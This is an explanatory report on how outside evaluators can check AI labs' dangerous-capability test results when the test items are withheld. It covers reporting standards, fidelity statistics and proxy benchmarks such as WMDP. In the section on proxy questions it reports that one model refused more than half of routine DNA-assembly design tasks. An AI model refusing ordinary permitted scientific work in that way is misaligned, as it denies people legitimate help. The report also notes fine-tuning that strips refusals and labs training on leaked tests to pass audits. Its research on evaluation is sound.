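# Reproducing dangerous-capability evaluations without the restricted test data

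## What is being reproduced, and why are the test items withheld?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can perform, or help a person perform, tasks that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. AI companies, some government institutes and specialist testing groups run these tests on new models, usually before release. An early paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), argued that the tests are needed because developers and regulators have to know what a model could do before they can decide whether to train it further, release it or put it behind stronger security. The paper proposed separate tests for a model's inclination to do harm.

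Companies publish many of the results in model reports or system cards, but they publish much less of the tests. A reader may learn what a model scored on a private set of questions about biological weapons without being able to see any of them. A restricted item is a test question or task withheld from the public, along with its reference answer and grading rule. The custodian is the body that holds these items and decides who may use them. An outside evaluator is a third party who wants to know whether the published result is right and can query the model but cannot see the items.

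### The parts of an evaluation

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, describe ProtocolQA, a common biology test that asks AI systems to find errors planted in public laboratory protocols. A harmless example could use a classroom recipe for extracting DNA from strawberries. In the real recipe, the pupil mashes the fruit with salt and detergent, strains it and pours ice-cold alcohol on top, which brings the DNA out of solution as white threads. The question writer would change the alcohol to cold water and ask why no threads appeared.

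The altered recipe and its question make up the item. The reference answer is that DNA dissolves in water but not in cold alcohol, so the pupil should put the alcohol back. The evaluator gives the item to a specific model version, such as the product customers use or a snapshot from weeks before release with its safety filters off. Elicitation is whatever the evaluator does to bring out the model's best performance, including writing the prompt, providing tools such as web search, training the model further, and choosing the number of attempts. A grader then decides whether each response succeeds. A line of code can grade a multiple-choice answer, but a free-text answer needs a second model or a person with a rubric.

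Say there are 100 such items and the model gets 71 right. Its score of 71 means little until someone sets a threshold, a level that triggers some action. If trained biologists average 75, the company might decide that a model scoring 75 or above needs stricter safeguards, and this one would fall just short. A test about growing a pathogen also has items, a score and a threshold.

### Why custodians keep items back

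The obvious reason to withhold test items is that their content is hazardous, and this concern extends beyond the questions. Shevlane and colleagues warn that other people could train their own models on a dataset of dangerous questions and answers. They are also wary of publishing elicitation techniques, since a method that draws a dangerous ability out of one model may work on a similar model held by someone more likely to misuse it. In some cases they would withhold even the result, and they cite the remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. The reference answers are probably the most sensitive part because they supply the help an attacker lacks, and a detailed rubric gives much of the same help. The hazard argument does not seem to cover the name of the model version, the number of items or the kind of grader.

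Classification is a legal restriction, so a custodian cannot release classified items just because they judge them safe. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapon design, no matter who writes it. A custodian of nuclear test items may therefore be unable to show them to an evaluator who lacks a clearance, even a trustworthy one. The restriction covers items, reference answers and rubrics, and it can extend to the model's responses, because a correct response may contain the same information.

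Leakage into training data is a concern even when the test content is harmless. If a test set gets onto the internet, developers may train on it by accident, or deliberately to pass an audit. Either way, the score no longer measures the ability. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers and auditors keep some tests private for this reason. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because a data-retention rule would have exposed its private questions. The tests are abstract reasoning puzzles of no use to an attacker, so leakage was the only reason to protect them. Leakage justifies withholding items and reference answers, but not the elicitation, the model version or the score.

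Developers' commercial interests mostly affect what they disclose about elicitation and when they share scores. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that developers may leave out elicitation details because these have commercial value or might aid attackers. Shevlane and colleagues add that scores shared before release could alert competitors, who might then rush their own releases and spend less time on safety. Ho and Berg point out that a company also has some incentive to test or report too little, because an alarming result brings extra safety work.

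### Three things "reproducing" can mean

To rerun the same test, an outside evaluator needs the same items and grader, and ideally the same model version and elicitation. An evaluator who lacks the items has to get a custodian to run the test. If the new score agrees with the published one, allowing for chance variation, then the company ran the test as it described, but the agreement is not evidence that the test was a good one.

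Outsiders can more easily test the same claim with new items. The claim behind the strawberry score is that the model finds faults in laboratory protocols slightly less well than a trained biologist. An evaluator can check this by altering a hundred other protocols and giving them to both biologists and the model. The model's score may differ from the original, since the new protocols may be easier, but it should still be slightly below the biologists' score. If it is, the result is in one respect better evidence than an exact rerun, because the finding no longer depends on one set of questions. A different result would have several possible explanations.

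An evaluator can estimate a model's score on the restricted test without using any dangerous questions, by working out what it would probably be from the model's results on other tests. This could work because, as Shevlane and colleagues observe, dangerous-capability results will often correlate with a model's overall capabilities. But a developer who removes biology papers from the training data may produce a model that is generally strong and bad at virology, and the estimate will then be too high. Someone also has to disclose at least a few real scores to check how good the estimates are.

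### Mismatches that have nothing to do with the items

Suppose the company reported a score of 71, below the threshold, and the evaluator's new recipes give 78, above it. The new items may be easier, but differences in the grader, the elicitation or the model version could each produce a gap of that size.

Reed and colleagues give an example from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions by the biosecurity group SecureBio on troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI's models o1 and o3 both scored 59% when OpenAI ran the test in a form where the model picks a single answer. SecureBio later ran both models in its recommended form, where the model has to identify every correct statement, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier form had probably reached its ceiling and hidden a real difference between the models. OpenAI had also used an early variant with a slightly different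 question set, so the answer format may not account for the whole change. An outsider who got 44% for o3 and compared it with OpenAI's 59% might have concluded that someone had made a mistake.

How evaluators score refusals can also change results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests in which Claude Opus 4.8 could answer prompts that Claude Fable 5 refused. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when those substitute answers were included, but significantly lower when evaluators counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. These were general tests, but the same problem can arise in dangerous-capability evaluations because models are likely to refuse dangerous questions.

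SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with the API's biological content filter disabled. A member of the public who tried the same questions on the released product might be testing a later checkpoint, and would probably encounter the filter. Companies have differed over which version they report. According to *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a post from the research group FAR.AI about an older generation of models, OpenAI gave results for o1 both with and without safeguards, Anthropic used "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term, and Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards in place. A clearer case is Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which Anthropic ran its final safety tests on the version it released, according to the November 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability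 Evaluations* (2025).

Even a company's own past scores may not be comparable with its new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* warns that policies, graders, datasets and other details change over time, so readers should generally not compare its scores directly with those in earlier system cards. The warning accompanies tests of disallowed content, but the same kinds of details could also change in weapons tests.

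The best evidence that scores can disagree without hidden test items comes from ordinary benchmarks. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results, many of them on tests such as MMLU-Pro whose questions anyone can download. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. In 181 groups of results, more than one organization had reported on the same measure, and in 94 of those the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% cut-off. That cut-off ignores sampling variation, so some of the 94 may be noise. Still, outside evaluators would do well to include a control, in which they run a public test that the company also reported, using their own prompts and grader, and compare the two scores. If both sides used the same edition of the test, different items cannot explain a gap.

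### How much model reports disclose

To separate these causes, an evaluator needs the company to describe what it did. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for such descriptions after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and it has 28 criteria in six categories:

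| Category | Criteria | Examples of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat the test bears on; an example item with a response |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number of items; how graders worked and how far they agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Exact model version; safeguards active during the test; elicitation techniques |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or maximum scores; uncertainty and number of runs |
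| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the test, or why there is no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | Overall conclusion; what evidence would have overturned it |

The standard assesses the quality of the reporting, so a company could meet every criterion with a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a highly detailed report may not let others replicate all the results, because these may depend on private model versions, tests or scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). An outside evaluator could therefore learn what to imitate from a report with a full STREAM score, but might still be unable to rerun the test.

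In October 2025, Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three model reports from that spring: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted 23 criteria instead of 28, presumably because several are alternatives (a test has either human graders or an automatic one). Of the 23, 16 were at least partly met in at least one report, and eight of those were fully met in at least one. No report met the other seven. Individual tests did much worse than these combined totals. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, but 8 of 22 for its long-form biorisk questions. Anthropic's best test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's best met 5 of 19.

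The missing seven include some of what an outside evaluator most needs. None of the companies printed an example question, gave full details of its elicitation or said concretely what results would have changed its conclusion. For instance, a reader cannot tell whether Anthropic's private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions" called for recalling facts or for planning, so anyone writing substitute questions would have to guess.

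The study was small, and its three authors had all helped to write STREAM. However, two analysts judged most of the tests independently, all three discussed the judgments, and the companies had a chance to object. The reports they chose were among the most detailed of their time, so the typical report was probably worse. The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's survey is consistent with this. Its compilers rated Anthropic's biological and chemical reporting on Claude Opus 4 as highly detailed and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderate, and found none for DeepSeek's R1.

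Newer assessments are broader and no more encouraging. Reuel and colleagues checked whether published results included the basic settings needed to rerun the test, and 96.5% lacked at least one. The maximum response length was missing for 95.6% and the temperature, which controls how random the responses are, for 93.9%. For 180 pairings of model and benchmark, they had results from both the developer and someone else. The developers' entries gave none of the basic settings, and the others gave 16.6% of them on average. Some of these gaps may come from how the database was filled, since a leaderboard can omit settings that a paper's appendix contains. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, examines frontier models of 2026 and finds that outsiders cannot reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results.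 Those results depend on internal testing frameworks, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or configurations that the public interface does not offer. Simula's researchers found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

### Is the secrecy justified?

Ho and Berg, writing for the research organization Epoch AI, reviewed eight companies' biological tests in June 2025 and concluded that readers could do little more than take the companies' word. They thought fear of spreading dangerous information was "unlikely to be the full story". Their main example is a trial in which Anthropic measured how far Claude Opus 4 helped people plan the acquisition of a bioweapon. People with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that baseline, or 125%. This threshold makes sense only if the scale runs past 100%, and Anthropic had not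 published the range of possible scores.

Omitting the range of a scale is hard to defend on grounds of hazard, because knowing the range does not help anyone build a weapon. Ho and Berg also object to omitting the kinds of elicitation a company used and the identity of its red-teamers, the people it asks to attack or misuse the model. Their view on elicitation is compatible with that of Shevlane and colleagues, who list it among the hazards, because a company can state that it trained the model further and allowed ten attempts per question without releasing the training data or the prompts.

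The rubric is a harder case. Ho and Berg grant that Anthropic may have withheld it to avoid revealing specific dangerous capabilities, and they acknowledge "genuinely difficult tradeoffs". In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) go further and hold that many safety details are legitimately confidential, but they also complain that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test. Both points seem right insofar as they concern different parts of the evaluation. The case for secrecy is strong for items and reference answers, but weak for item counts, score ranges, numbers of attempts and model versions. Developers could often publish part of a rubric, showing the points for each step but removing the technical content. Reed and colleagues recommend similar redactions for example questions, such as blacking out the name of a pathogen, and note that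 publishing one question risks far less leakage than publishing a whole test.

When details really are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer share them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. The statement helps readers judge whether to believe the score, but an outside evaluator trying to write a comparable test still doesn't learn the details.

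## How is the fidelity of a reproduction measured?

Fidelity is how closely a reproduction matches the restricted result. An outside evaluator who writes substitute questions, or estimates the restricted score in some other way, needs to know how far to trust the result. Several measures of fidelity exist, and they can give very different results because a substitute test can rank models correctly and still give every one of them the wrong score.

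In the constructed example below, a custodian runs five models on a restricted test and an outside evaluator runs the same five on a substitute. A score of 60 or more on the restricted test triggers stricter safeguards. The last column shows the results of a correction that uses two of the restricted scores.

| Model | Restricted test | Substitute | Difference | Corrected substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
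| A | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20.0 |
| B | 35 | 52 | 17 | 36.0 |
| C | 50 | 63 | 13 | 50.7 |
| D | 65 | 74 | 9 | 65.3 |
| E | 80 | 85 | 5 | 80.0 |

### Rankings and correlations

Spearman's rank correlation, the loosest of the common measures, depends only on the order of the models. The evaluator ranks the *n* models on each test, takes the difference *d* between each model's two ranks, and (if there are no ties) computes

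ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A ρ of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order. Here every *d* is zero, so ρ is 1. It would also be 1 if the substitute scores were 81, 82, 83, 84 and 85, which would put all five models over the threshold.

ρ gives mistakes at the top of the ranking no more weight than mistakes anywhere else. If D and E swapped places on the substitute, ρ would only fall to 0.9, although these are the two models a regulator would care about most. This problem is common. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) compared dozens of language-model benchmarks in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* and found that two benchmarks can agree well across a wide range of models but poorly on the top few.

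Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves. With *x* for a restricted score, *y* for a substitute score and bars for averages, it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The Pearson correlation equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line of any slope. In the example it is 0.9998, even though the substitute is much too easy for the weaker models.

Even when two tests' scores correlate fairly well across many models, the prediction for a single model can be very uncertain. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compares 34 models on a coding test, SWE-bench Verified, and a science test, GPQA Diamond. The correlation is 0.72, but the 95% prediction interval for a single model's science score is plus or minus 16.2 points. A model with a predicted score of 50 could therefore score anywhere from about 34 to 66, which is too wide a range to tell whether it would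 pass a threshold of 60.

### Errors and threshold decisions

The mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the two scores:

MAE = Σ|y − x| / n

The mean absolute error (MAE) for the five models is (20 + 17 + 13 + 9 + 5) / 5, or 12.8 points. MAE doesn't show the direction of the errors (here the substitute's scores are always too high) or how they are distributed. An MAE of 5 could mean that all five scores are off by 5, or that one is off by 25 and the rest are exact.

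A linear correction removes nearly all of this error. Suppose the custodian discloses the restricted scores of A and E. These are 60 points apart, while the substitute scores are 45 points apart, so each point on the substitute is worth one and a third on the restricted test. The line through the two models is

corrected score = 4/3 × substitute score − 33.3

and it brings the MAE down to 0.4. But the evaluator could not have found that line without the custodian. Substitute scores running from 40 to 85 would fit restricted scores running from 5 to 50 just as well, and both correlations would be equally high. Real scores would also scatter around the line, so two of them would rarely be enough.

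Whether the two tests put a model on the same side of the threshold may matter most for a safety decision. Agreement is the number of models for which they do, divided by *n*. Before correction it is 4 out of 5, because C scores 63 on the substitute but only 50 on the restricted test, which is a false alarm. The correction removes the false alarm because the threshold of 60 on the restricted test corresponds to 70 on the substitute, and C scores below that. A miss, where the substitute score is below the threshold and the restricted score is above it, is usually worse than a false alarm, so evaluators should count the two separately.

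Threshold agreement and the MAE measure different things. If the threshold is 60, scores of 59 and 61 are two points apart but lead to opposite decisions. If 19 of 20 models are far below the threshold and one is above it, a useless substitute on which every model scores zero would agree with the restricted test for 95% of the models.

### Agreement on individual responses

The strictest method compares the reproduction with the original on each individual response. Both must be given the same inputs, so the method doesn't work when substitute questions replace the restricted ones. It works when an outsider's grader and the custodian's grader score the same set of responses, or when a distilled copy of a model and the original model answer the same questions.

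The simplest measure is the share of responses on which the outsider's grader and the custodian's grader give the same verdict. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) gives this measure for comparing a model grader with a human one. It can mislead when successes are rare. If the custodian's grader passes 10 of 100 responses, an outsider's grader that fails every response will still agree with it 90% of the time.

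Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the two graders passed responses at their usual rates but independently of each other. It equals the product of the two pass rates plus the product of the two fail rates. For the grader that fails everything, p_e is 0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, so kappa is zero. If another grader passes 10 responses, five of which the custodian's grader also passed, the raw agreement is again 90%, but p_e is 0.82 and kappa is 0.44. Kappa doesn't show whether the disagreements follow a pattern, so even when it is high, they could nearly all be about unusual responses such as partial answers.

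### A full validation from face recognition

In *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) carried out a full validation in a field where privacy is the obstacle to using real data. They tested whether computer-generated faces could replace photographs of real people in evaluations of face-recognition software, which decides whether two pictures show the same person. They ran 24 existing models on 12 synthetic datasets and 7 standard real ones. They drew 3,000 matching and 3,000 non-matching pairs from each synthetic dataset and estimated confidence intervals by resampling 10,000 times.

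Two synthetic datasets, MorphFace and Vec2Face, did best. Each had a Pearson correlation of 0.90 and a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with the real benchmarks, averaged over four error rates and all seven benchmarks. Their accuracy scores differed from the real ones by 3.0 and 3.2 points on average. They agree with the real benchmarks roughly as well as the real benchmarks agree with one another, which seems a fair standard for a substitute.

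The synthetic and real scores matched much less well at strict security settings. One of the four error rates is the share of genuine pairs a model rejects when its cut-off is strict enough to reject every impostor. The synthetic and real results for this rate differed by 23.8 points for both datasets. Borsukiewicz and colleagues therefore suggest using the two datasets to estimate accuracy directly, but using them only to rank models on the stricter measures.

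ControlFace10k and SynMulti-PIE, the two datasets designed for testing, were among the worst. ControlFace10k had a Spearman correlation of −0.52, so it tended to reverse the ranking. SynMulti-PIE had a Pearson correlation of 0.64 but a Spearman correlation of 0.03, perhaps because a few very weak models did badly everywhere while the order of the rest was close to random. A third dataset, CemiFace, had images that were statistically closer to real photographs than those of the two best datasets, but its average Spearman correlation was only 0.65, so realistic images were not enough to reproduce the ranking closely.

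There are two reasons to discount the headline figures. The researchers picked the two winners using the same 24 models that produced the figures, which probably inflates them a little. They also proposed their pass mark after seeing the results. It requires both correlations on accuracy to be above 0.9, with the lower ends of the intervals above 0.75.

Face recognition is also a much easier setting than a weapons test. The researchers had seven real benchmarks, so they could make every comparison themselves and measure how much results normally differ between real tests. An outside evaluator typically has only one restricted test to reproduce and no access to it. Face-recognition models don't refuse to answer or need careful prompting, and each pair of images has a known correct answer, so there is no free text to grade. A high correlation for synthetic faces is evidence that substitutes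 can work in principle, but it is weak evidence of how well a substitute virology test would work.

### Designing a validation for a restricted test

A custodian and an outside evaluator checking how good a substitute biology test is should write down, before running any models, which measures they will use and what values would count as success. Otherwise they can pick whichever measure looks best afterwards, and the five-model example shows how much choice they would have. Perlitz and colleagues found that researchers had used different cut-offs for "high" agreement, including 0.7 and 0.8, and that Pearson correlations ran about 0.2 higher than Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, on the same data. The choice of measure alone could therefore turn a fail into a pass.

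*RehearsalBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI models predict the effects of changes at companies, is a good example of how to measure fidelity. It set five criteria in advance for comparing its ranking of 12 models with a ranking based on real changes. The comparison met all five, with a Spearman correlation of 0.92. The paper also checked how much this result depended on particular cases, and leaving out the changes at two US banks lowered the correlation to 0.73.

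They also compared the benchmark with simpler ways to rank the models. Ranking them by price per output token put 67% of pairs in the right order, and the benchmark did better. For a substitute biology test, the natural comparison is a general test of knowledge and reasoning. If a general test ranks the models as well, the biology questions add nothing to the ranking.

The choice of models matters as much as the choice of measures. Perlitz and colleagues recommend testing at least 10 models, picked at random from the whole range, and reporting results separately for groups of similar strength. They found that with only a few models, the correlation between the same two chat benchmarks could be anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.99. Some models also have to be kept out of the calibration, because a model whose restricted score helped the evaluator choose questions or fit the correction line can't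 then be used to test whether the substitute works. Holding out whole families is safer, because models from one developer often share training data and methods. *EvalBuilder* (2026), a project on benchmarks built by language models, follows a similar rule and reports ranking accuracy separately for pairs that include a held-out model. It also checks whether the new benchmark spreads the models out as much as the old one. The substitute in the five-model example spreads them out less.

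Both sides should run their tests more than once. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) found that only 33.4% of the code-benchmark evaluations it reviewed had any repeats. If a model scores 50 on the restricted test one day and 56 the next, a six-point gap between that test and the substitute may be random variation. Repeats don't remove the error that comes from having few questions. With 33 questions, the size of Anthropic's private bioweapons set, the score of a model with a true success rate of 50% has a standard error of about 9 points.

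The number of models limits precision in the same way. By the usual approximation, a Pearson correlation of 0.9 has a 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.99 with five models, 0.67 to 0.97 with 12, and 0.78 to 0.96 with 24. These intervals assume independent models, so five versions of one model family would not count as five independent models. The interval in *RehearsalBench* also leaves out some uncertainty, because it treats the benchmark ranking as fixed even though the benchmark scores have their own errors.

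Finally, the custodian should do the comparison. The evaluator sends the custodian the substitute scores, the correction line and a predicted restricted score for each held-out model. The custodian then computes the measures and publishes them. This way, the evaluator never sees a restricted item and cannot adjust the predictions after learning the actual scores. When the custodian is also the developer, it has a stake in the result, so it would help to publish the paired scores as well.

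### Why past fidelity may not hold for a new model

An evaluator can validate a substitute only on existing models, but usually wants to use it on future ones. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studied a closely related problem, testing 11 methods for estimating a model's score on a full benchmark from 50 of its questions, across 19 benchmarks. Most of the methods learn from older models whose full scores are known. The best method was off by 2.7 points on average when the new models came from the same pool as the old ones, but by 12.8 when it learned from the weaker half of the models and had to predict the scores of the top 30%.

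Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found much the same with a better method. Its mean absolute error rose from 1.5 to 10.5 points when it had to predict stronger models, and its Spearman correlation fell from 0.95 to 0.65. When they held out a whole model family, the error stayed at 1.5 points and the correlation fell only from 0.94 to 0.91. So stronger models seem to be harder to predict than models from an unfamiliar developer, at least among ordinary public models.

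Bowyer and colleagues observed that their method tends to underestimate models near the top of the scale. A very strong model may get all the chosen questions right, so the method can't measure how much stronger it is than the others. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, an underestimate could cause evaluators to miss dangerous capabilities in the models most likely to have them.

New models can differ from older ones in which questions they get right, as well as in strength. Zhang and colleagues used the kappa formula to measure how closely a new model's pattern of right and wrong answers matched those of older models, and nearly every method made larger errors when the match was weaker. In the five-model example, the correction line could overestimate a sixth model if its developer had filtered biology papers out of the training data or trained it on the published substitute questions.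 Neither problem would have shown up in the first five models.

Some methods lose less accuracy. One is based on item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model. Its error rose only from 1.9 to 3.7 points in the tests by Bowyer and colleagues. The simplest method, averaging a model's results on a random sample of the questions, had about the same error on similar models (4.8 points) as on stronger ones (4.6 points) in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. It doesn't depend on older models, but it requires real items, so only the custodian of a restricted test could use it. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) likewise found that a few scores from a newly released model improve predictions more than extra data on older ones. A custodian could therefore test each new model on a small random sample of restricted items to check whether the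 substitute's prediction is still accurate.

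## Can less hazardous questions stand in for the restricted ones?

A proxy test replaces the restricted items with questions that are safer to share. These questions test knowledge that an attacker would need before the hazardous knowledge, or that usually goes along with it. For example, a model that can't explain why cold alcohol brings DNA out of solution is unlikely to be much help with a harder procedure that includes the same step. An outside evaluator can run a proxy test without a custodian's permission, but needs some reason to believe that models with high proxy scores would also do well on the restricted items.

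### Writing and filtering WMDP

The main public example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000. They started from threat models, which set out the steps an attacker would have to take, and then asked what the attacker would need to know at each step. In computer security, for instance, the steps run from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine after breaking into it.

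WMDP divides the knowledge in each field into three levels of hazard and draws its questions from the middle one. In computer security, the lowest level includes the fact that ransomware is a type of malware, the middle level includes reverse engineering, and the highest includes the ability to attack power grids. Some questions cover precursors of hazardous knowledge, such as research on enhancing known pathogens, which comes before the development of new ones. Others cover components. For example, a question can test knowledge of a cyberweapon's payload, trigger or way of spreading without describing the whole weapon. In chemistry, where a single topic can contain both harmless and very sensitive questions, the question writers aimed for questions near the boundary.

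At least two experts from different organizations checked each question for quality. Experts also flagged questions they thought contained sensitive information, and the team dropped these immediately. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts reviewed every question in those fields. Lawyers then helped assess the set against US export controls.

Because of this filtering, the proxy is weakest on the most hazardous material. Li and colleagues left out some areas of biology entirely, and included little on the release of a pathogen beyond historical cases. A model could be unusually good at the steps they left out, and its WMDP score would not show it.

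### The check against 122 withheld questions

Li and colleagues also had 122 especially hazardous biology questions that they did not publish, so they could compare the proxy with something closer to a restricted test. They tested Zephyr-7B, a small open model, before and after "unlearning", a kind of training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Their method disrupts the model's internal activity on biology papers related to the test but keeps it the same on ordinary Wikipedia text. Accuracy on the public biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the withheld questions also fell, and Li and colleagues concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for hazardous knowledge.

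Two versions of one model are very weak evidence for that conclusion. A straight line passes through any two points, so the correlation between the tests would be perfect as long as both scores fell. The unlearning was also imprecise. It greatly lowered the model's score on introductory virology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but not its college biology score. By the same reasoning, those virology questions would also count as a proxy for the withheld ones.

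The experiment shows that unlearning also damaged knowledge outside the public questions, which matters for making a model safer. But an outside evaluator needs to know whether a model that beats another by ten points on WMDP would also beat it on the withheld questions. Li and colleagues also unlearned two larger models, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, but tested only Zephyr-7B on the withheld set. Testing all three would have given six data points instead of two, though still from only three separate models. Even a successful check would probably overstate how well the public questions predict results on a custodian's test, since both sets came from the same project and the custodian's test would have different writers and a different threat model.

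### Separating ability from willingness

Proxy questions can also measure the ability of a model that refuses dangerous requests. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, FAR.AI, 2025) tested four commercial models this way on WMDP-Chem, the chemistry part of WMDP, which has roughly 400 multiple-choice questions. The models almost never refused to answer them. Each model's accuracy is a lower bound on what it could do without its safeguards.

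GPT-4o rewrote the questions as open-ended requests so that the test could measure willingness. Llama Guard, a safety filter, classified 39 of these requests as unsafe, and only those were kept. Another automated grader then judged how far each model complied. The scores below are out of date, as newer models have replaced all four.

| Model | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
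|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

An evaluator using only the open-ended requests would have grouped o1 with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The multiple-choice questions suggest that o1 had much more chemistry knowledge than Gemini and was just less likely than GPT-4o to reveal it. This matters because someone who steals the model or bypasses its safeguards could get that knowledge.

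Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions of the four models without safeguards, so they could not check the ability estimates directly. As a similar test, they trained open Llama 3 models to stop refusing. Refusals fell sharply, and multiple-choice accuracy stayed about the same. This is decent evidence that the accuracy scores reflect ability rather than willingness to answer. The compliance figures are less precise, because with 39 requests a rate of 50% has a standard error of about 8 points.

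The method works only if models answer the mild questions, and some newer models refuse even fairly routine biology. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) asked models to design DNA fragments for Gibson assembly, a standard way of joining pieces of DNA. Claude Opus 4.6 refused more than half of these tasks and got a perfect score on the ones it attempted. An outside evaluator who counted refusals as failures would have given it less than 50%.

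### When two tests of one skill disagree

BioLP-bench and ProtocolQA test the same skill, but ProtocolQA is multiple-choice, while BioLP-bench requires the model to describe the error in a protocol in its own words. If either were restricted, the other would look like an obvious substitute.

| | ProtocolQA | BioLP-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 48% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 17% |
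| o1-preview | 81% | 36% |
| Human experts | 79% | 38% |

The first two models are five points apart on ProtocolQA, but GPT-4o's score on BioLP-bench is more than twice Claude's. Guessing explains little of this difference between the benchmarks. A random guesser would get about 20% on ProtocolQA, and correcting for that gives scores of 35% and 41%, which are still close.

The two tests give more similar results when models are compared with human experts. The experts also scored about half as high on BioLP-bench, so it may simply be harder, and o1-preview roughly matched them on both tests. The results still differ for the weaker models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 61% as high as the experts on ProtocolQA but only 19% as high on BioLP-bench. The expert groups also differed, with PhD-level scientists taking ProtocolQA and graduate students taking BioLP-bench.

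These scores also show how badly a correction line can fail. Suppose BioLP-bench were the restricted test, and its custodian disclosed the scores of the two weaker models. The line through them would predict about 72% for o1-preview, twice its actual score. Some of that error may come from differences between test runs. OpenAI's own run of ProtocolQA, for example, gave GPT-4o 57% instead of 53%. The two calibration models are so close together that a difference of a few points in one score greatly changes the slope of the line.

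### Evidence from rebuilt tests

ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench were designed differently. Researchers in other fields have rebuilt existing tests using the original method, which gives a better idea of how much scores change when only the items change. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the test for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by gathering and labelling new photographs in nearly the same way as the original team. Existing models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs, but their ranking hardly changed.

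The new photographs seem to have been slightly harder. When the researchers selected photographs whose labels human annotators agreed on more often, most of the drop disappeared. So a small difference in how they chose the items was enough to lower every model's score by more than ten points. Without a correction, a substitute like this would rank models well, but the original threshold could not be applied to its scores.

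*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Hugh Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a rebuild of GSM8K, which is a popular set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. People wrote about 1,200 problems without help from language models, and the researchers matched them to the originals in difficulty. Many of the strongest models did about as well on the new problems as on the old ones, but some model families lost up to 8 points. Models that were more likely to reproduce the text of GSM8K tended to lose more, which suggests that they had partly memorized it. Unlike the drop on ImageNet, this drop varied between models, so it could change their ranking.

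With a restricted biology test, memorization would distort the comparison in the opposite direction, because only the proxy is public. A model's proxy score could then rise from year to year while its score on the restricted test stayed the same. WMDP has been public since 2024, so an evaluator who uses it should probably also write some new questions of the same kind to check for memorization.

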